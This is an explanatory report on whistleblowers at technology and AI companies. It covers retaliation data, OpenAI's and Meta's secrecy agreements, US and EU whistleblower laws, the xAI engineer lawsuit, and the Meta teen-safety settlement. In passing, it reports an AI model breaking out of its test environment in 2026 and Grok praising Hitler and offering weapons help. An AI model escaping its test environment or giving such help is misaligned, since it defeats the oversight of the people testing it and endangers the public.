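The best-known figures on what happens to whistleblowers come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales. The paper covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result.

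That percentage is alarming, but it describes a few dozen people at most, since 17% of 216 is about 37 and some of them stayed anonymous. It also relies on the employees' own accounts. The anonymous employees were probably safer, so the rate for everyone who exposed a fraud could be lower.

Surveys cover many more people and much smaller complaints. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, asks workers whether they have reported misconduct and what happened next. In 2020, 79% of the American workers who had reported something said they suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017 and 22% in 2013. Changes in the sample or in what people call retaliation probably explain part of the rise, since retaliation itself is unlikely to have more than tripled in seven years. The survey's definition includes being ignored by a supervisor as well as losing a job.

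Evidence on health is more limited, and good evidence on later earnings is scarcer still. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden et al., 2019) covered 27 Dutch whistleblowers. About 85% had severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression, distrust or trouble sleeping, and 48% had them at a clinical level, far more than in the general population. The researchers could not compare the same people before and after they spoke up, and those who had suffered most may have been the most willing to take part.

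These figures are only a rough guide to what happens to technology workers. Fraud is illegal, but most of the proposals in the earlier sections concerned lawful products, so an integrity researcher who complains may have less legal protection and more trouble proving the complaint. However, a leading AI researcher can often choose between several employers, while someone who exposes accounting fraud may struggle to find another job in the same industry. Policy analysts and contractors have less of this advantage. The study of fraud is therefore better evidence that retaliation is a serious risk than of how large the risk is at Meta or OpenAI.

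Famous cases are an even worse guide to the rate of punishment, because people who win an argument at work seldom talk to reporters. Suppose 1,000 employees raise concerns and their companies punish 100 of them. If 20 of those 100 go public and only 9 of the other 900 do, then 20 of the 29 public cases (69%) involve punishment, although the true rate is 10%.

Other cases are missing from the public record because people left quietly. Until 2024, former OpenAI employees who explained why they had resigned risked losing shares worth millions of dollars under the company's exit terms, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out that year. So the record leaves out successful complaints and some failed ones, and nobody knows which group is larger.

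### Those who stayed and those who moved

People who stay rarely become well known, but they account for most of the changes described so far. Facebook's integrity staff got the company to stop rewarding chains of reshares on civic and health posts, and that change outlasted their team. In 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra based on alignment tests its own staff had run. Employees who resign give up the chance to influence such decisions from inside. But staying can take a very long time to produce results, as it did for the Instagram researchers who recommended private accounts in 2019, and some of their colleagues will have stayed for years and achieved nothing.

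People with rare skills can most easily move to a rival company. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whom Fortune listed among the departing safety researchers, did the same, then moved to another start-up. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021. Such moves let people continue their research with better support, and they give companies a reason to treat safety staff well. But they also leave fewer critics at the company the researchers were worried about.

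Others have tried to influence companies from outside. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote "I think I can be more effective externally" in a post quoted by PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. He then founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, founded METR, and former Facebook integrity workers founded the Integrity Institute. These groups can publish conclusions that an employer might have suppressed, but they depend on companies for access, which is why Korbak and his colleagues worried about METR.

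A few have moved into government. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left in 2021 to start a research group and later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its safety and security committee, which has final approval over safety decisions, according to 华尔街见闻. The company's own safety staff can still only advise on those decisions. Christiano did not leave OpenAI in public protest, so his path may not be open to Gebru or Korbak.

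## Secrecy agreements and legal protection for whistleblowers

People who leave a technology company usually remain bound by contracts they signed on their first and last days there. Breaking these contracts can cost them a great deal of money.

### What a departing employee has signed

Nearly every technology worker signs a confidentiality agreement when they join a company. It bars them from sharing the company's private information, which can include a study of teenagers' sleep as well as source code. The agreement normally still applies after they leave.

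A non-disparagement agreement prohibits criticism even when it reveals no secret. Unlike defamation law, it can also prohibit true statements, so someone who truthfully says "my manager ignored my safety report" may be in breach. Companies typically ask departing employees to sign one in return for severance pay, as Facebook did with Sophie Zhang.

Many employment contracts also require disputes to go to private arbitration, where an arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. This can be faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, but the public can't attend, and courts overturn the decision only on narrow grounds. Much of the evidence about Meta in earlier sections came from court cases and would probably have stayed secret in arbitration.

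The rocket company SpaceX has had mixed results with its arbitration clauses. In *Joel Soileau v. Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California sent a former employee's lawsuit to arbitration. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), another judge refused to do the same with a security manager's lawsuit because her claims included sexual harassment, and a federal law lets people with such claims choose to go to court. No equivalent law covers people who say their employer's product is dangerous.

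Shares can put even more pressure on employees. Start-ups pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she loses $1.25 million. She would normally keep the rest of the shares, but if the company is private, she may need its permission to sell them.

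### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also barred employees from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

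Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and gave OpenAI the power to do so. Altman may not have read every clause he signed. But the fact that OpenAI never used this power is a weak defence, because the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

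Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. Their confidentiality agreements still applied. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

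The Washington Post reported in July that whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said in response that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

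The company withdrew its threat within days of the press coverage, although some staff had faced it for years. The agreement's secrecy probably helped it last, since people deciding whether to sign couldn't easily find out what others had done.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Facebook dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy, in 2017. She signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir whose accusations against executives include working on censorship tools to get Facebook into China. Meta called the book a mixture of old and false claims, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

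Meta took Wynn-Williams to arbitration over her severance agreement. The day after her book came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and to stop making disparaging remarks. He found that Meta would probably win on the contract, without deciding whether the book was true.

Wynn-Williams's publisher had signed no agreement with Meta and kept selling the book, which became a bestseller. In April 2025 she testified to a US Senate subcommittee, and Meta called her testimony false. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta responded that the figure came from an agreement she had entered voluntarily and that she had not yet had to pay anything.

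The order did little to hide Wynn-Williams's allegations and may have attracted readers to them. But it stopped her from answering journalists' questions or replying when Meta disputed her account, so the public had less chance to find out which parts of her book were accurate.

### When the harm is lawful

Many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but ethics teams often worry about lawful products. No general US law required Instagram to hide like counts or make teenagers' accounts private. A researcher who took the forecasts about private accounts to a regulator would have had to identify a law that Meta was breaking.

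The US has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues note that one federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. New York gives private-sector workers similar protection, while most other states protect only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who warned the government that a model might break out of a test, before one did in July 2026.

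US companies can legally sell many harmful products, but they may not mislead their shareholders about anything important. Frances Haugen's lawyers, at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, therefore presented the harm to Facebook's users as something the company had misled investors about. They sent the SEC a series of complaints comparing Facebook's public statements with its internal documents.

One complaint concerned Facebook's public claim that its software found more than 90% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. An internal document estimated that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on Facebook. Both figures could be correct. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, of which its software found 38 first, the company can report a rate of 95% while 960 messages stay up. The lawyers argued that the higher figure alone would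 mislead investors.

This approach works only if the company has said something misleading. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that silence alone does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading investors. Suppose Dana, the reviewer in the earlier examples, finds that her company's hiring software ranks women too low. She may have something to report to the SEC if the company has falsely told investors that it tests all its software for bias, but probably not if it has never mentioned bias. Employees therefore have less to report when their company publishes less about its harms.

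Haugen's complaints to the SEC gave her a lawful reason to hand over documents, but the agency announced no case against Facebook over the complaints in the following three years.

### What current laws cover

An employee's protection depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells:

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud on investors and breaches of SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | Labor Department, then federal court; job back and lost pay |
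| Dodd-Frank Act (US, 2010) | People who report to the SEC, including staff of private companies | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Federal court; job back and double lost pay; a possible reward |
| SB 53 (California, in force 2026) | Employees of advanced AI developers whose work covers serious safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act | Lawsuit; court order against retaliation; legal fees |
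| Silenced No More Act (California, 2022) | Employees in California | Workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful | Anyone, including the press | The secrecy term is void |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities or, in some cases, the public | National courts; the employer has to justify its treatment of the worker |

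An SEC rule also prohibits using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. The rule applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. These rewards can be 10% to 30% of what the government collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Anthropic's employees also gained the Sarbanes-Oxley protections when its shares began trading in November 2026.

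California's SB 53 deals directly with AI, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee's concern that ChatGPT was encouraging individual users' delusions would be unlikely to meet that threshold. A product engineer who discovered a dangerous flaw by accident might not qualify for protection, because assessing such risks isn't her job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

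SB 53 is more useful to an employee who can show that her employer has broken a written promise. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so she can report a breach of the framework even if no catastrophe seems likely. This gives the frameworks described earlier some legal weight inside the company, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less or attach more conditions. Large developers must also give covered staff a way to report anonymously inside the company, and send monthly updates on the company's response to anyone who uses it.

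Ifeoma Ozoma, a former public policy employee at Pinterest, helped bring about California's Silenced No More Act after breaking a secrecy agreement to accuse the company of discrimination. The law requires a non-disparagement clause in a separation agreement to state that the worker may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, and it gives the worker at least five business days to consult a lawyer. But it does not abolish non-disparagement agreements, so a former employee can discuss sexual harassment much more safely than they can criticize a lawful chatbot for flattering its users. The law was already in force when OpenAI was using its exit terms.

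The European rules come closer to protecting someone who reports a dangerous product. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be illegal. Article 87 applies the whistleblower directive to breaches of the act from August 2026. A worker can go public if the authorities fail to act by the deadline, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. An employer cannot use an arbitration clause to remove these rights.

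However, the directive depends on each country's courts and authorities for enforcement. A researcher in San Francisco could report a problem to European officials but would probably find it hard to use European law to get her job back.

### The proposed US law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect workers who warn their employer or the government about an AI system they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Employers couldn't use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep disputes out of court. According to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could go to the Labor Department or a federal court.

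The bill has fairly broad support. Its Senate sponsors come from both parties, and the House version has a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte. More than 20 public interest organisations asked Congress to pass it, citing retaliation and non-disclosure agreements, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. The latest recorded action on the Senate version was its referral to committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved their versions of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).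 The amendment can still become law if negotiators include it in the final text. Otherwise, Grassley's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Obernolte's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. But it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, workers might gain a federal protection but lose some of their protections under SB 53.

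Even the Grassley bill may leave out some of the people who know most about a model's dangers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could fail to protect evaluators hired to test models, and employees who report breaches of state AI law. The defence amendment extends protection to contractors, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Protecting contractors matters more as companies rely on outside evaluators such as METR, which is at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with a dismissed researcher.

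### A former engineer's lawsuit against xAI

A lawsuit filed on 9 June 2026 may show how far existing California law protects people who raise concerns about AI safety. Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, alleges that the company fired him for raising such concerns. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, give his account in *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026). SpaceX is a defendant because it bought xAI in February 2026.

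Kim joined xAI in April 2024. He says he repeatedly warned managers that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and asked for stronger tests and for training to make it refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless". In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He found that the model treated racial groups differently and sent a report on this to the legal department in August.

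On Friday 12 September, Kim briefed Musk on the project. The following Monday, in the week Kim planned to present his work to the company's leaders, Ba told him the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser, objected by telephone. According to Kim, Hendrycks later told him that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal. Kim says that Musk expected proper testing but Ba disregarded him, and he does not accuse Musk of opposing safety. He also says that Musk never answered a message asking for his job back.

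California's main whistleblower statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any law. So Kim's lawyers, like Haugen's, had to connect their client's safety concerns to particular laws. Kim's lawyers argue that instructions for making weapons could violate a federal law on explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and that xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. They also cite a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI.

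Some of these connections look weak. The weapons law applies to someone who knows that the recipient intends to commit a violent crime, and a chatbot company seldom knows what a user intends. The California provision reads more like a statement of principle than a prohibition. But Kim only has to prove that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI broke these laws, not that it did.

The timing of Kim's dismissal helps his case. A second California law he relies on presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected complaint, and xAI dismissed him within weeks of his report. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that it had another reason. A manager may lawfully end a project he considers useless, though Kim's claim that the reason kept changing would make that defence harder to believe. Hendrycks could be an important witness but isn't neutral, because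 he runs the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit.

Kim also says xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. He wants punitive damages and compensation for lost pay and emotional distress. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). By early December, no answer from them or ruling had been reported. Kim has asked for a jury trial, but if his contract contains an arbitration clause, the companies may try to keep the case out of open court.

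### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a rival trained its model. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that a former engineer had allegedly taken. A judge dismissed the lawsuit because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced him to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

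Security is a stronger reason for secrecy at an AI company. A public account of how a model broke out of its test environment could help someone repeat the attack. Publishing the full results of a test in which a model gave dangerous help might teach readers how to get the same help.

Staff also need to be able to disagree candidly. An engineer who expects her messages to reach the press may stop writing down her doubts, and the company may miss a problem it could have fixed. This is a reason to keep internal discussion confidential, but it does little to justify barring former employees from criticising the company in general terms. Non-disparagement agreements are the hardest to defend on any of these grounds, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement already protects secrets.

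Several laws are meant to protect both secrets and whistleblowers by limiting who receives the information. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a worker report a suspected violation of the law by disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. SB 53 directs reports to the authorities and to people inside the company rather than to the press. The EU directive lets workers reveal trade secrets when necessary to expose a breach, but authorities must not use or disclose those secrets more widely than they need to. The Silenced No More Act instead lets workers speak to anyone about unlawful conduct, but companies can still protect trade secrets unrelated to that conduct.

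The employees who signed the 2024 open letter accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, but they wanted anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and the freedom to go public if those channels failed. A company could object that this would let employees decide for themselves when a channel had failed. The EU directive partly answers that objection by giving the authorities a deadline to respond.

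## What courts and regulators have made companies change

The documents Frances Haugen copied helped to start a case by US states against Facebook, though they did not lead the SEC to bring one. The states' case ended in August 2026 with a court order requiring the company, now called Meta, to adopt several changes its own staff had proposed years earlier.

### From the leak to a trial

The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on the documents in September 2021. State attorneys general investigated Meta after those reports, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The states might have investigated without the leak, since 44 attorneys general had already urged Meta in May 2021 to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram. But the documents showed them that Meta had studied harm to teenagers in detail,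 and the attorneys general, unlike journalists, could compel the company to hand over more.

In October 2023, many states sued Meta together in federal court in California, and nine attorneys general sued in their own states. They accused Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

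Meta tried to stop the federal case by citing Section 230, a US law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (California Attorney General, 2026) reports that an appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal on 10 August 2026 and refused to halt the trial. The trial opened in Oakland eight days later with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey.

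The states relied heavily on insiders. Arturo Béjar testified that Meta's break reminders were "designed to fail" because they were easy to ignore and off by default. Jurors then heard recorded testimony from Elena Davis, a Meta researcher. According to Claims Journal, she read from her own report, which said the company could give Facebook "less potential to be habit-forming".

George Volichenko, the former Instagram data scientist, testified two days before the settlement. He had noticed that only 0.165% of teenagers turned on a prompt to take a ten-minute break. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, citing Bloomberg, reports that his manager told him not to worry about such figures because the team existed partly to protect the company against lawsuits. This account rests on Volichenko's memory of a single remark, but if it is accurate, the team could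 do part of its job without helping any teenagers.

Meta signed the settlement on 25 August, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, attributed the deal partly to "devastating evidence that was emerging in the trial" (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The testimony may have affected the timing, but the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years (Oregon Department of Justice, *Joint Motion for Entry*, 2026).

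Meta also had a lot of money at stake. The four states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties, and Meta had told the court that the total could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered very unlikely. On money alone, paying $17 billion for certain is better than a 9% chance of paying $200 billion.

### The payments and the auditor

The court has entered the settlement as a consent judgment, which makes it an enforceable order. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it on 26 August 2026, the day the parties filed it (PPC Land, 2026). The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Meta denies the allegations and admits no wrongdoing.

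The states announced a total of up to $17.1 billion. PPC Land added up the payments listed in the settlement and found that Meta must pay about $12.2 billion, plus another $5 billion only if its rivals adopt similar limits. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, including $5.3 billion that depends on rivals. Its figures are higher apparently because they include Texas's separate deal, which was worth more than $1 billion according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

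Meta will pay most of this in yearly instalments over a decade. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) puts the cost at about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly ten days of Meta's profit. That is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the payments alone are unlikely to change how it designs its products. The required product changes could matter more.

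An independent auditor will check whether Meta makes the required changes. The states and Meta choose the auditor jointly, and Meta pays. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and messages, and can question staff. If the auditor finds a serious gap, Meta has 30 days to write a plan for closing it, which the auditor must approve. The auditor will produce five annual reports and publish a summary of each.

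Few internal ethics teams have had the power to require a plan and then reject it. But the auditor can't fine Meta, and enforcing the judgment is up to the states and the court. Meta is also allowed to withhold legally privileged material, mainly confidential communications with its lawyers. This exception could matter because lawyers sometimes take part in safety discussions, as when they edited the well-being team's slides for Adam Mosseri.

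The judgment separately bars Meta from misleading people about how well its safety features work. If that clause had applied in 2021, the states could have challenged Mosseri's statement about break reminders, which left out how few teenagers had set them. But the auditor has no role in enforcing the clause, and the states can invoke it only if most members of a six-office committee agree.

### What staff proposed and what the court ordered

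The table sets the main terms for teenagers beside the internal record described in earlier sections.

| Feature | What staff proposed or tested | What Meta did then | What the judgment requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like counts | 2019: tested hiding them (Project Daisy) | Offered hiding as an option in 2021 | Hidden by default on all posts; only a parent can change this |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | 2020: senior staff opposed lifting a temporary ban | Lifted the ban but did not promote the filters | Blocked for teenagers |
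| Break reminders | 2021: asked to test them as a default for new teenage users | Refused the test and launched them as an option; made them a default for teenagers in 2024 | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day |
| Daily time limit | | Showed users how long they had spent | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram; only a parent can relax it |
| Notifications | About 2023: proposed turning on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers | Offered it as an option | Off from 10pm to 7am and muted in school hours, with some exceptions |
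| Private accounts | 2019: recommended them for all teenagers | Declined in 2020; introduced them for some new users in 2021 and all teenagers from 2024 | Meta must keep the default it already has |

The court's order to hide like counts came about seven years after the Daisy test. The order is narrower than Daisy because it covers only teenagers, but it also stops them from seeing the counts on their own posts, which Daisy did not do.

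Some of the terms change less than they appear to. Meta (2026) says it already had a policy of blocking teenagers from cosmetic-surgery filters and will now extend it to extreme makeup filters. Private accounts were also already in place. The judgment mainly stops Meta from reversing these existing measures, which is useful because another team can easily undo a safety change to improve its own figures.

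The judgment also includes a requirement that resembles, but is weaker than, the project on appearance-related posts that Mosseri had rejected. Meta must maintain measures that interrupt repeated exposure to posts about topics such as weight, muscular bodies and cosmetic procedures. Such posts may be harmless individually but harmful in large numbers. Meta says Instagram already has these measures.

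The changes in the table overlap with what the staff had asked for partly because the states' lawyers had read the internal documents and asked for the same things. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that the staff were right. Meta's agreement suggests that the changes are workable, but not that they help. The best evidence on like counts still comes from Daisy, whose measured benefits were small.

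The judgment may produce better evidence, because it requires Meta to give the auditor figures on how the pauses affect teenagers who use its apps for at least an hour a day, and on how well it detects teenagers with several accounts. Nobody can judge the results yet, because the pauses are due by late December 2026 and most of the other changes by late February 2027.

The two-hour limit goes further than any documented staff proposal, but it has large gaps. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it, so a teenager who has spent two hours on short clips can carry on with a half-hour video. Meta may not suggest this when the limit is reached, but it now has a reason to offer more long videos. Similarly, after Facebook changed its News Feed formula in 2018, publishers adapted to whatever it rewarded.

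### Objections to the settlement

The time limit and night-time block last only five years unless rivals adopt similar rules, while most of the other terms last ten. If Meta introduces the limit in February 2027, a child who turns 13 in the summer of 2032 may never be subject to it. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) calls the whole arrangement a ten-year experiment. An expiry date has some merit for untested rules, because the states could ask for something better once they have seen the results. But Meta won't have to renew or replace the terms when they lapse, even if they have worked.

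If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent terms, Meta would have to limit teenagers to an hour a day on each app and extend the night-time block from six hours to nine, both for the full ten years. The states would receive the contingent money only if rivals with annual profits above $10 billion also made matching payments. *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* (Swift, 2026) reported on 28 August that none of the three companies had said whether it would join.

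Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. If so, limiting only Meta's apps would lose the company users, and the drop in hours on those apps would overstate the benefit to teenagers. The argument is plausible, but Meta also benefits if its competitors face the same restrictions. Calvert lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms of the deal. Regulatory capture means that a regulated company gets the rules written to suit itself. *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) similarly suggests that the deal could help Meta by bringing its rivals under the same restrictions.

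The details partly support this criticism. If a state later agrees to easier terms with one of the three rivals, it must loosen Meta's terms to match. The states also stand to gain $5 billion if those rivals sign, so they have a financial reason to prefer Meta's model to one that might suit another app better. Still, "capture" is a strong word for an agreement that Meta reached in the second week of a trial, after years of opposing the lawsuit. If rivals adopt the terms, the rules for Meta's own apps will also become tougher.

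Age checks reduce users' privacy. To find teenagers, Meta has to estimate the age of every user in the states covered, including adults. It must also use information such as device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to link accounts that belong to the same teenager. If a new user claims to be an adult but hasn't been through an age check within 14 days, Meta will treat them as a teenager. The settlement requires Meta to delete data it collects only for checking age once it no longer needs them. This reduces the privacy risk, but people will still be less able to use the apps anonymously.

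The settling states also gave up child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs to develop software for detecting users under 13, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. The case was partly about collecting children's data, but Meta can hardly train such software without examples of young children's accounts. Meta is not allowed to use the data for advertising.

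Even accurate checks will miss many teenagers. If Meta uses commercial software, it may wrongly classify up to 3% of those aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17 as adults. If it had six million users in the younger group and four million in the older one, the rules would allow up to 580,000 teenagers to avoid all the limits. If Meta uses its own software, the first-year thresholds are 7% and 14%, which would raise that number to 980,000. The Center for Digital Democracy objects that Meta has a commercial interest in these classifications. Annual tests by an accredited outside body partly address this objection, but the center wants outsiders to have much fuller access to the systems.

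Another objection is that some of these rules would violate free-speech protections if the government passed them as laws. A statute closing Instagram to every 17-year-old at midnight would restrict much lawful speech. Meta can agree to close its own service at night, just as a newspaper can choose not to publish something, but teenagers had no say in the settlement. Courts have recently become more willing to treat product design separately from speech. PPC Land reports that on 5 August 2026 a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. That ruling concerned a California law and doesn't settle whether a state could impose a night-time block.

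The broadest complaint is that the settlement changed features but not the recommendation system. The Center for Digital Democracy says Meta will still have every reason to capture as much of young people's attention as it can, because it sells that attention to advertisers. Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of the accounts they follow and remind them of it every 90 days. But the feed is optional unless a parent who has set up supervision requires it, and few of Meta's users have taken up optional protections in the past.

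This complaint is largely right about the ranking of posts, but it understates what a time limit can do. Apart from the exceptions, even a system that is very good at holding a teenager's attention has only two hours a day to do it. The center itself welcomes the changes as protections that children should have had years ago.

### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

New Mexico did not join the settlement because it had already taken Meta to trial on its own. The state sued in December 2023, after its investigators posed as children on Meta's apps. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

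Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled in August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal claim that governments have often used against polluters. He compared the psychological harm to children with pollution, Education Week (2026) reported, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million to fund treatment for young people. This brought the total to $942 million.

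He also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots, and warnings on the apps. New Mexico's limit averages about three hours a day, which is looser than the settlement's limit of two hours a day. Because it is monthly, it also lets a teenager spend ten hours on Instagram on a Saturday. But the judge imposed it without Meta's agreement, and its terms don't depend on what TikTok does.

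Meta said it would appeal, and Education Week reported that the company had no deadline for introducing the changes. Before the ruling, Meta had warned that it might withdraw its apps from New Mexico. It objected especially to the state's request that it verify with 99% accuracy that young users were at least 13, which Meta called impossible, according to Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico*.

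The New Mexico case depended less on leaks than the multistate one did, because the state's investigators had gathered their own evidence by using the apps. They could show what happened to an account presented as a child's, but not what Meta's managers knew. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reported that the jury concluded Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Internal documents and testimony from former employees are the natural evidence for such a finding, and Béjar was a witness in this case too.

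A young woman sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, saying that their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. On 25 March 2026 a jury found both companies negligent and awarded her a combined $6 million. Meta said it would appeal this verdict as well. Her lawyers also used internal company documents and questioned executives, including Mosseri, but they had to prove that the apps had harmed her in particular, and company research on teenagers in general can't prove that.

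The verdict did not require either company to redesign anything. It matters because thousands of similar lawsuits are still pending, and the states' settlement did not resolve them. A thousand awards of that size would cost $6 billion. But juries may decide other cases differently because each plaintiff has a different history.

### Regulation in the EU and the UK

These cases all came years after the decisions the plaintiffs complained about. A regulator can act earlier if the law requires a company to consider the risks before launching a product. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks such as harm to children's mental health and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Platforms must also assess these risks before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide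 annual revenue, which would be about $12 billion for Meta based on 2025 figures.

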